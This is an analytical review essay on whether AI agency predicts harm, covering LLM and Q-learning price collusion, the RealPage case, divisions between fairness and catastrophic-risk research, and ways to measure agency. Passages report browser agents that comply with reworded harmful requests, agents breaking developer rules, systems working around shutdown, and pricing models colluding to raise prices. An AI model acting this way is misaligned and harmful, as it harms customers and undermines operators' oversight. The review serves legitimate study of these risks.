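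Language models can reach high prices much faster than Q-learning. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told models in everyday language to maximise a firm's long-term profit. They gave the models past prices and their own sales, but did not tell them that their competitor was software. Pairs of models quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level. An August 2026 version of the paper reports the same result with GPT-5.2.

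Small changes in the prompt's wording changed prices and profits. A prompt that repeated the aim of long-term profit brought the firms close to cartel profits, while one that mentioned selling more by cutting prices led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level. The first prompt also produced more written reasoning about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, the researchers reset a simulation to an earlier point and replaced the model's reasoning with a passage from another run that advised against a price war, and prices rose substantially. An owner who writes "focus on long-term profit" could therefore raise the prices her customers pay without meaning to.

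Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that Q-learning algorithms can also earn excess profits in a simulated financial market. The algorithms had private information about an asset's value, and they profited at other investors' expense by trading cautiously, which kept the price from revealing that information. When there was little random trading, the algorithms could detect a rival's aggressive trade from the price and punish it by trading aggressively themselves. When there was a lot of random trading, punishment was impractical, but profits stayed high because the algorithms undervalued aggressive trading after a few unlucky losses and then tried it too rarely to correct the estimate. The researchers call the first mechanism artificial intelligence and the second artificial stupidity.

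### Slow learning and design choices

The broader objection from artificial stupidity is that some apparent collusion may only be poor learning. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms also needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. At one price change an hour, 500,000 periods would take 57 years. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulation first, but the real rival might behave differently from the simulated one, and competitors can exploit an algorithm while it is still experimenting.

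Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) report in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that results with Q-learning depend heavily on its settings and on whether the competing algorithms are alike. They tested seven other learning methods in a market where customers always buy from the cheapest seller. After 10 million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings that did not involve a method called UCB had reached competitive prices.

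Two of the methods show that a long planning horizon is neither necessary nor sufficient for high prices, even though it made a large difference in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. Two PPO algorithms competed prices down, although PPO is a form of reinforcement learning that counts future rewards. UCB does not plan and only estimates which price earns most, but two UCB algorithms kept prices 93% of the way from cost to the highest price allowed. Hansen, Misra and Pai explained a similar result in 2021 by noting that two copies of UCB can test the same prices at the same time, so neither learns how much it would earn by undercutting the other.

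Bichler and colleagues also found that language models behaved differently depending on how they were deployed. Models that set a price every period and saw their rival's full price history kept prices high. Models that received only summaries of past results, and set a range of prices for the next 25 periods, drove prices down through competition. The deployments differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered, but a regulator who inspects only the model and its instructions could miss the cause of high prices.

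Language models have removed the problem of slow learning, and firms are starting to use them for pricing. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and the Chinese resale site Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools. It is less certain whether the results carry over to markets with many sellers, changing costs and human managers.

### Rents set with RealPage

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2022, a ProPublica investigation reported legal experts' concerns that the software could lead to cartel-like behaviour. Renters then sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators, and the US Justice Department brought its own case in 2024. The government alleged that RealPage fed landlords' private data into its algorithm to align their prices, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust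 Dispute* (2026).

The terms that RealPage accepted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) indicate which practices the government wanted to stop:

- **Shared data:** RealPage may not use competing landlords' private data when it recommends a rent, apart from a narrow exception for new properties. It may train its models only on such data that is at least a year old and does not come from current leases.
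- **Software features:** landlords who let the software accept its own recommendations must set the limits themselves. Any cap on price changes must restrict increases and decreases equally, and the software may not lower a landlord's target number of leases.
- **Human conduct:** RealPage may not reward anyone for accepting its recommendations. Its pricing advisers may not pass on one landlord's private data to another, and its user meetings may not discuss pricing strategies.

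These terms still allow software designed to maximise a landlord's revenue. Most concern information and people, and landlords could have exchanged private rents through a consultant with a spreadsheet. The rule on target numbers of leases comes closest to restricting the algorithm's strategy, since leaving apartments empty can support higher rents. The dispute therefore seems to involve shared data and alleged human agreement more than algorithmic agency, although software made it possible to combine the data and adjust rents on a scale that no consultant could match. The settlement terms are imperfect evidence of this, because they reflect bargaining as well as the causes of the alleged harm.

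No court has ruled on whether RealPage or the landlords broke the law. A judge approved the government's settlement in May 2026 (MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, 2026). On 15 October a federal court in Tennessee approved the renters' settlements, worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026). The settling companies deny wrongdoing (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, official settlement site).

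Researchers could measure the effect of the shared data by comparing rents at buildings that use RealPage's software and similar buildings that don't, before and after the company changed its software under the new rules. If the gap shrinks while the software continues to maximise revenue, the shared data probably mattered more than the algorithm's goal.

### Sudden losses and gradual overcharging

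The table gives rough ratings of each case on Chan and colleagues' four characteristics. The row on learned collusion describes Calvano and colleagues' algorithms.

| Case | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Very low: fixed rules | High | Very low: the counter had stopped working | None | More than $460 million lost in 45 minutes |
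| Flash Crash selling program | Low: sell 9% of volume | High | Moderate: a volume target | Very low: used only the previous minute | Severe price falls, mostly reversed within half an hour |
| Learned collusion | High: only profit specified | High: prices took effect at once | High | High | Prices stay above the competitive level |
| RealPage | Moderate: designers chose the method | Varied: a landlord could review rents or accept them automatically | High: landlords' revenue | Moderate: predicted demand and lease renewals | Alleged overcharging for years |

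The two sudden accidents came from the programs with the least agency. The programs only had to be fast, have direct access to a market, and lack a limit that would have stopped them. More sophisticated goals might even have reduced the harm, since a selling program that took price into account would probably have slowed down.

Learned collusion depended on goal-directed learning. A program that follows a fixed price list can't learn that high prices are profitable, whereas even UCB, which doesn't plan, could get stuck at high prices while pursuing profit. This supports Chan and colleagues' expectation that goal-directedness contributes to systemic harm, and gives more qualified support to their claim about long-term planning. The evidence applies only to collusion that nobody arranged, because people have run cartels without any software.

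The difference also matters legally, because American law against price-fixing generally requires an agreement between competitors. The renters could point to people who shared data and attended meetings, but customers of two firms whose algorithms had separately learned to keep prices high might have no agreement to point to.

### What regulators have said about AI agents

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the British financial system, warned that AI trading models might take similar positions and react in the same way during a crisis. That danger resembles the Flash Crash and requires little agency. The committee also warned that a model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely, without its managers intending it. This would require a system that pursues profit and can anticipate the effects of its trades,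 as in the experiments on collusion.

FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, listed risks from AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. They included agents that act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, take many steps that are difficult to trace, or optimise a badly designed reward. These risks are close to Chan and colleagues' four characteristics, but FINRA was advising firms on supervision and did not claim that the risks grow together.

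Competition officials have focused on responsibility. In a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department told companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

The warnings from the Bank and FINRA concern what could happen, and neither body reported a market crash caused by an AI agent. Existing safeguards suit some of these dangers better than others. After the Flash Crash, American regulators introduced a five-minute pause in trading for any covered share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. This pause works whether the cause is forgotten code or an agent with a plan, but it would not prevent a gradual rise in margins at two petrol stations over a year.

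## Agency as common ground for fairness and catastrophic-risk research

Researchers who study the dangers of AI fall roughly into two groups. Fairness researchers study harms that are already happening, such as discrimination, surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies. Chan and colleagues presented their argument at FAccT, one of the main conferences for fairness research. Catastrophic-risk researchers study what much more advanced AI might do, including whether it could escape human control or cause human extinction.

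The usual names for these fields, "AI ethics" and "AI safety", are misleading. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that biased police software threatens the safety of the people it affects, and that concern for future generations is an ethical view. They also argue that many people fit neither group.

### The quarrel in its participants' words

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models, but the paper's authors rejected the letter. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Their joint statement,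 quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, complained of "fearmongering and AI hype".

Emily Bender, another co-author, accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, wasted energy and bias (Goudarzi, 2023). The complaint is that attention is limited and talk of extinction diverts it from people AI companies are already hurting.

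In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) writes that catastrophic-risk researchers object to the insistence that their concerns are "pernicious and ought to stop", but rarely to fairness research itself. He adds that critics seldom explain why the arguments for extinction risk are wrong, and that when they do, their counterarguments "tend to disintegrate upon closer inspection". His main example is a debate in which he took part, so he is not a neutral judge.

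Geoffrey Hinton has called the possibility that AI will replace humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". He ended the sentence by saying that bias and discrimination are happening now and that people need to confront them urgently. Häggström accuses two fairness researchers, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, of leaving out that ending when they quoted Hinton.

Bristow and colleagues think much of the dispute comes from one factual disagreement. Catastrophic-risk researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. Fairness researchers generally consider this impossible or very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Agency is therefore close to the centre of the dispute, which makes it a surprising place to look for common ground.

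### Why agency might join the two fields

Chan and colleagues avoid much of this disagreement by treating agency as a matter of degree. Someone who thinks uncontrollable AI is a fantasy can still accept that the furniture shop's month-long campaign is harder to supervise than its draft email. Both fields also share three concerns about agency.

| Concern | Example from fairness research | Example from catastrophic-risk research |
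|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Officials rely on automated decisions that they cannot explain or correct | A system works around attempts to switch it off |
| Unaccountable power | A few companies control software on which everyone else depends | A system, or the company that owns it, becomes too powerful for governments to restrain |
| People left out of an objective | A hospital algorithm predicts costs and underestimates how ill Black patients are | An advanced system pursues a goal that gives no weight to human welfare |

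The examples in the last row have a similar structure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete objectives applies whether the objective omits a minority's health or everyone's survival.

But the two fields often explain such omissions differently. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), safety researchers tend to see a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers ask whose interests the objective represents. This difference matters for software that maximises landlords' revenue, because its objective leaves out tenants but may be exactly what the landlords wanted.

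Chan and colleagues drew on both fields, though they did not present their paper as an attempt to reconcile them. They usually began with a subject that fairness researchers already studied. For example, they cited research on how automated decisions disempower individuals, then asked how whole communities might lose power to more agentic systems. To explain how this could happen, they used ideas common in catastrophic-risk research, such as instrumental goals. They cited both *Stochastic Parrots* and Steve Omohundro, whose chess-playing robot Johnson and Verdicchio had criticised.

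Their remedies also came from both fields. They recommended model cards and limits on computing power. Fairness researchers helped develop model cards, which are short documents about a model. They compared their proposed agency threshold to an earlier campaign by fairness researchers against using deep learning to predict criminality.

The paper's argument does not depend on extinction being likely. A sceptic might still suspect that it was bringing catastrophic-risk ideas into a fairness conference under another name, because Chan's funders included Open Philanthropy and the Effective Ventures Foundation. Both are associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and that many fairness researchers distrust. But that September, Chan and Jan Brauner also argued in *Time* that doomsday risks were no reason to stop talking about present harms.

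### Similar restrictions for different reasons

Mitchell and Yoshua Bengio publicly disagreed about the pause letter in 2023, but both later argued for limits on AI agents. Mitchell, who had criticised the letter, was the lead author of the 2025 paper opposing fully autonomous agents. Bengio, who had signed it, co-wrote the proposal to ban sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and led the proposal for a non-agentic "Scientist AI".

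These papers reach common ground without sharing a theory. Mitchell and colleagues approvingly cite Chan and colleagues on the need to anticipate risks from increasing agency, but they doubt that AI systems have agency in the philosophical sense and prefer to speak of autonomy. They worry about what people lose by giving up control. In one of their examples, a criminal hijacks an agent to steal confidential information, then uses that information to damage the reputation or finances of the agent's user. Cohen and colleagues worry mainly about deception by capable planners.

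Applying the proposals by Mitchell's and Cohen's groups to four systems shows how far they overlap.

| System | Mitchell and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A modest coding agent that writes and runs code without limits, on short tasks | Oppose | Outside the ban |
| A very capable agent that plans years ahead but uses only tools people have written | Not fully autonomous | Ban |
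| A very capable agent that plans years ahead and writes and runs code without limits | Oppose | Ban |
| The hospital algorithm | Not fully autonomous | Outside the ban |

The groups agree on restricting the third system, and that agreement could be enough to pass a law. But it might not last if new evidence emerged, because they disagree about what would justify lifting the restriction. If someone proved that a long-term planner would never deceive its operators, Cohen and colleagues would have much less reason to ban it, but Mitchell and colleagues could still object that its users would trust it too much or lose their privacy.

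### Measuring the divide

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used a keyword search and then a language model to select the papers on AI safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. About 45% of these matched only safety keywords, 46% matched only ethics keywords, and 9.5% matched both.

They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. They also counted how many pairs of authors were linked by a chain of at most five collaborations.

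| Pair of authors | Share connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Both in safety | 23.6% |
| Both in ethics | 15.0% |
| One in each field | 16.9% |
| One in each field, if labels were random | 21.5% |

Safety and ethics research are clearly more separate than chance would predict. But a safety researcher and an ethics researcher were slightly more likely to be connected than two ethics researchers, so part of the separation reflects how few connections ethics researchers have to each other.

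Other results also make the divide look less stark. In the network, 51% of authors had work that matched keywords from both fields. The 83.1% figure probably excludes them, since it is hard to see how collaborations between single-field authors could otherwise be so dominant. Roytburg and Miller warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the whole network.

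In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) looked at what safety researchers study. They screened 2,666 papers from academic databases and 117 found through the references of influential work, and kept 383. The most common of eight types of risk was noise and outliers, such as mislabelled data that makes a classifier unreliable. The least common was "undesirable behavior", which included theoretical work on rogue agents and the few papers that directly discussed existential risk.

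By this count, most safety research concerns neither extinction nor discrimination, so describing the field as two opposed camps leaves out a lot of ordinary engineering. However, the search method favours this result. It looked for words beginning with "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", and it left out most preprints and all online forums, where catastrophic-risk researchers publish much of their work. The search also ended on 1 November 2023, before most of today's AI agents existed.

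Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, which neither study above does. Their three experiments included 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about catastrophic risks, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing.

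Reading the catastrophic stories raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The stories did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which was not significant. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

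This is good evidence against a large distraction effect on public opinion, at least shortly after people read a few headlines. But Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* warns that regulators and researchers could be distracted as well as the public. Unlike a survey respondent, a minister with one hour a week for AI or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose which risks to prioritize.

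Häggström points out that attention to one field can also increase the total attention available to both. He cites a 2023 analysis in which Erich Grunewald found that attention and resources for AI ethics grew substantially in the months after the open letters. ChatGPT's popularity and other events may explain that growth, so the letters' effect on budgets is still uncertain.

### Other ways to build a bridge

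Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed in 2021 that the two groups could cooperate without settling their theoretical differences. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons. For example, judges can agree on a verdict while disagreeing about how to interpret a constitution.

This describes the overlap between Mitchell's and Cohen's groups well. It also fits a 2023 statement by the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, whose members agreed that present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention", according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. Such agreements don't require anyone to change their mind, but they give little guidance on new cases because people who support a rule for different reasons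 may disagree about extending it. The second system in the table is an example.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a more theoretical connection between the two fields in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, which distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, that gradually weaken a society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. On this view, reducing present harms also helps prevent catastrophe.

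In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues make the related argument that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less reason to listen to workers. Human influence could then shrink permanently without any system planning to seize power. David Krueger co-wrote both this paper and Chan and colleagues' paper.

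Both theories connect present harms to catastrophe more directly than agency does. They also allow for damage caused by simple software, which a theory of agency explains poorly. But they can make present harms seem important mainly as steps towards something worse. This is a weakness because the hospital algorithm's patients deserved better care whether or not their treatment made society more likely to collapse.

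### Whether a shared word is enough

A shared word can fail to unite researchers. Roytburg and Miller observe that safety researchers treat "alignment" as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. Bristow and colleagues use the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, which is general enough for most people to accept, and a conception, which is one detailed interpretation of it. The two fields could share the concept of agency but hold different conceptions of it, disagreeing about which agents matter and whom to protect first.

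Suppose a regulator can fund only one of two projects. One would stop a benefits agent from wrongly cutting off 1,000 poor families this year. The other would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people by one in a million, saving 8,000 lives on average. Fairness researchers and catastrophic-risk researchers might agree that greater agency had increased both dangers. But catastrophic-risk researchers, whose values Bristow and colleagues describe as mainly utilitarian, would probably choose the second project. Fairness researchers might reject the estimate or think the worst-off should come first.

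Similar language is therefore weak evidence of convergence. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that public concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms such as lost jobs, whereas messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. Catastrophic-risk campaigners could start talking about jobs for tactical reasons without changing their priorities. Counting keywords could also mislead. Roytburg and Miller treat "agentic AI" and "loss of control" as safety terms, so a fairness researcher who started writing about agents could appear to bridge the two fields without working with anyone new.

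A better measure would be to classify researchers by what they published before 2023, then check whether those from different fields now coauthor papers about agents more often than papers about other subjects. Joint tests would be stronger evidence, especially if both fields used the results. Roytburg and Miller suggest a benchmark that requires a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat groups fairly. For agents, researchers could add a test of whether the system stays within its permissions.

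An experiment could test whether fairness and catastrophic-risk researchers share priorities as well as vocabulary. Both groups would read descriptions of the same deployments, in which the experimenters randomly vary the four characteristics of agency and the likely victims. They would estimate the harm from each deployment and divide a fixed inspection budget among the deployments. If greater agency raised both groups' estimates by similar amounts, they would share a view of how harm arises. If they still divided the budget very differently, they could work together on measuring agency but would have to negotiate over whom to protect first.

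## Whether agency predicts harm beyond what capability predicts

Suppose an insurer is setting a premium for the furniture shop's software and already knows how well the underlying model scores on capability tests. The insurer could also ask what the software may do without approval, how long it will run and how loosely the owner has worded its goal. Whether agency predicts harm beyond what capability predicts depends on whether the answers improve a forecast of how often the software will do harm, how badly or in what way.

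Owners tend to give more capable systems more agency, so more agentic systems could do more harm on average even if agency doesn't help predict harm once capability is known. The table shows 1,000 hypothetical deployments, half of which use a highly capable model. Owners have given a lot of agency to 80% of the highly capable systems and to 20% of the others.

| Deployments | Number | Harm rate if only capability matters | Harm rate if only agency matters |
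|---|---|---|---|
| Low capability, low agency | 400 | 2% | 2.8% |
| Low capability, high agency | 100 | 2% | 5.2% |
| High capability, low agency | 100 | 6% | 2.8% |
| High capability, high agency | 400 | 6% | 5.2% |

In both cases, 5.2% of the high-agency deployments cause harm, compared with 2.8% of the low-agency ones, so comparing agents with chatbots would not show which case is true. The deployments that help distinguish the cases are mainly those that give weak models a lot of freedom or strong models little, and there are only 200 of those. The more closely capability and agency are correlated, the more deployments a researcher needs to separate their effects. At a correlation of 0.9, estimating the separate effect of agency takes about five times as many deployments as it would take to reach the same precision if the two were uncorrelated.

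Agency can help explain harm and assign responsibility even if it doesn't predict harm beyond what capability predicts. If every owner gave capable models complete freedom, an insurer could already infer a system's freedom from its capability score. The missing approval step would still explain how a false description reached four thousand customers, and a court could still hold the owner to a duty to supervise her software.

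### Separate in principle, linked in practice

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice that developers can make without changing the model or its tools. They also separate it from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In one of their examples, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. Another agent has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback, so its agency is higher and its autonomy lower. Feng and colleagues want evaluators to measure autonomy and capability separately, since most current tests only count how many tasks an agent completes by itself.

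Shavit and colleagues also distinguish agenticness from performance and generality, but add that improvements in either may "unlock" a system's ability to act as an agent. Their definition blurs the distinction further because it grades how reliably a system achieves its goals with limited supervision and how hard those goals would be for a person. A more skilled model will score higher on both, even if its permissions stay the same.

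The argument against treating agency and capability as separate predictors of harm is that long tasks require skill. People won't leave a model in charge for a month if they have watched it lose track of an hour's work. As models improve, users can delegate more to them, and developers have a commercial reason to allow it. Capability and agency would then rise together, and a regulator could track both with one set of tests.

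### What time horizons measure

The best-known measure of this kind is the 50% time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that it was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, a rate of about tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

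A model with a long horizon has to both plan and write good code, because nobody helps it during the test. Once a company knows a model's horizon, separately measuring how well the model plans will probably add little to a forecast.

A model that can complete long tasks may still work unsupervised for only short stretches. In Anthropic's data, the median unsupervised stretch in Claude Code was about 45 seconds, although Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures the software's working time and the second a person's. Even so, most users apparently allowed the model far less independence than it could handle. Anthropic also observed that the longest stretches grew smoothly over several months instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users' trust and habits mattered as well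 as capability.

A 50% time horizon is also a poor guide to rare accidents, and an insurer cares more about the one run in a hundred that goes wrong than about the task length at which half of runs do. If a model with a 27-hour horizon made errors at a constant rate, it would have a 99% chance of success only on tasks of about 23 minutes or less. Real error rates may not be constant, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

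The horizons are uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3.

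Errors in capability scores could make agency look more useful for predicting harm than it is. A score might understate a model's capability, while owners who have watched the model work give it more freedom because of that capability. Agency would then improve the forecast only because it reflected capability that the score had missed.

Capability tests also cover some kinds of work much better than others. METR describes its tasks as "cleaner" than real work, and found that agents did worse on messier ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,304 papers on tests for agents. It looked for realistic public-sector tasks that form a complete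 process, along with measures of cost and fairness, and found no test that met all its criteria. A benefits agency would therefore have little reason to trust a harm forecast based only on capability scores.

### Ways to measure agency

A fair comparison also needs a measure of agency that isn't capability under another name. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues turn Dennett's intentional stance into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. A system is goal-directed to the extent that assuming it pursues a goal helps to predict what it does. The calculation works as follows:

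1. Choose the decisions to examine and a goal that the system might be pursuing.
2. For each level of success at that goal, find the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does.
3. Take whichever of these behaviours best predicts the system's actual choices, and calculate how much better it predicts them than random guessing.

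In symbols,

MEG = max E[Σ (log π(d | x) − log(1/n))]

Here d is an action, x is the information the system has when it chooses, and n is the number of actions available. π(d | x) is the probability of d given x under a behaviour from the second step. The sum covers all the decisions, E averages over what the system actually does, and "max" selects the best predictor.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can see whether cheese is on its left or its right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability p, the formula reduces to p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2.

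| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because its behaviour is just as predictable. MEG also mixes goal-directedness with competence and the length of the task. A hungry mouse with poor eyesight might go the wrong way a fifth of the time and score 0.19, the same as a sharp-eyed mouse that is only mildly interested in cheese. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, so ten such choices allow a score of up to 6.9.

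Applying maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) to a commercial product would be difficult. Researchers must be able to run different behaviours in the system's environment, so records of past actions are not enough. The result also depends heavily on which goals they consider. If those goals concern only the program's own actions, any completely predictable program counts as fully goal-directed, so researchers would learn little by applying MEG to the text a language model produces.

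*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that the definition has conceptual and technical problems and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This is a serious objection to treating MEG as a fact about the system alone, but it matters less for forecasting. If inspectors agree in advance on which goals to test, and the resulting scores predict accidents, an insurer can use them without settling what a goal is.

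In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues tried to measure goal-directedness separately from skill. They tested models on small parts of a task to estimate their abilities, then checked how fully the models used those abilities on the whole task. For example, suppose a model's results on the parts imply that it could build a tower of blocks 100 centimetres high, while random choices would produce one of 60. If it builds one of 80, it has used half of its advantage over random choice. They found that goal-directedness differed from task performance and was fairly consistent across tasks, and that most models did not use their abilities fully. This is some of the best evidence that at least one component of agency can be separated from capability, although the tasks were far simpler than running a business.

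Other methods examine the deployment instead of the model. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon et al., 2025) scores the code that connects a model to its tools on the impact it allows and the oversight it requires. Before any customer received an email, a reviewer could see from the shop's code that emails go out without approval. Code can't show whether an owner who must approve each email reads it first. Anthropic's records of how long agents work and how often users interrupt them are better evidence of that, but they exist only after people start using the product.

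*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) collects existing tests under Bent's five dimensions of agenticness. Many of these tests measure performance. One navigation score, for example, gives an agent full marks for reaching its destination by the shortest route, half marks for taking a route twice as long, and nothing for failing to arrive. Other tests count how often an agent chooses the right tool. These scores would add little to a forecast of harm that already included capability, so researchers who relied on them could wrongly conclude that agency doesn't help predict harm.

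Underspecification has no comparable measure, but researchers could estimate it by giving several people the same instructions and recording how much their plans differ. Ten people given the shop owner's instruction to raise sales by a fifth would probably produce ten different plans, but their plans for sending a particular email on Friday would differ little.

### Evidence that agency adds something

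Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers, each from a different team building AI agents. The researchers identified ten risks of agents in the interviews and compared them with the AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue that combines several earlier lists. The atlas did not fully capture three of them:

- **Policy violation:** an agent breaks the rules its developers have set. Eight developers raised this risk. One said of his agent's rules that "the constraints are not really constraints".
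- **Compounding errors:** failures build up as one part of the system passes its work to another. Seven developers mentioned this.
- **Compounding latency:** each extra tool or step adds to the delay. Four developers mentioned this.

These gaps show that a catalogue can miss problems that people notice when they build agents, but not that capability scores would fail to predict those problems. Compounding errors depend partly on how reliable each step is, which is a matter of capability. Compounding latency is often just an inconvenience. Policy violation is the best argument for measuring agency separately, because an agent can break a rule only if it has some freedom to act, but a model's propensity to follow instructions also matters.

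To reduce risks, seven developers limited their agents' autonomy, for example by requiring approval before a deletion, and eight limited the tools or how agents could use them. Fifteen made their agents less adaptable, in some cases by replacing free choice with a fixed sequence of steps. Lee and colleagues conclude that companies create risks by making products more agentic and then reduce those risks by making the products less agentic. The developers evidently believed that agency contributed to harm, but they lacked reliable ways to check whether their remedies worked. They also paid more attention to problems that threatened the product than to effects on society, so the interviews provide little evidence about systemic or delayed harm.

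Running the same model as both a chatbot and an agent gives a more direct comparison. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents* (Kumar et al., 2024) did this with 100 harmful tasks that involved a web browser. Models that refused a request in conversation often attempted it when they controlled a browser. After people reworded the requests to get around refusals, an agent based on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 tasks and one based on o1-preview attempted 63.

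The chatbot and the agent used the same model, so a capability score for the model alone could not have predicted the difference between them. A safety test done only in conversation would also have been misleading. However, the study counted attempts rather than injuries or losses, the rewording added to the agents' totals, and both models are now old. Most importantly, the agent differed from the chatbot in several ways besides its freedom to act.

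Chiang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate those differences in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* They attributed the agents' greater vulnerability to three design features: placing the user's goal in the system's standing instructions, generating actions over several steps, and observing web pages. Taking several steps is close to what Chan and colleagues mean by agency, but the placement of the goal is not, and a developer could change it without reducing the system's freedom.

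Experiments that varied goals and planning horizons also support the view that agency predicts harm beyond what capability predicts, because misconduct changed while the model stayed the same. But a forecast that included capability and agency and left out propensity would have missed much of the difference between models in Li and colleagues' workplace scenarios.

### How governance documents use agency

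Some governance documents use agency to decide which systems to examine. Casper and colleagues left out of their index any system without meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o. This was sensible for a catalogue of agents, but the index therefore lacks the low-agency systems a researcher would need for comparison. It also covers features and safety practices but doesn't record accidents. Public information about internal safety tests was available for only five of its 67 systems, and about external tests for six. The later edition by Staufer and colleagues records levels of autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale, which would help a researcher who could match the agents with reliable data on harm.

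The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability, which it divides into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It discusses agents within these categories rather than in a separate one. The previous edition also covered bias, privacy and copyright, where a system's capability is often a poor predictor of the harm it does.

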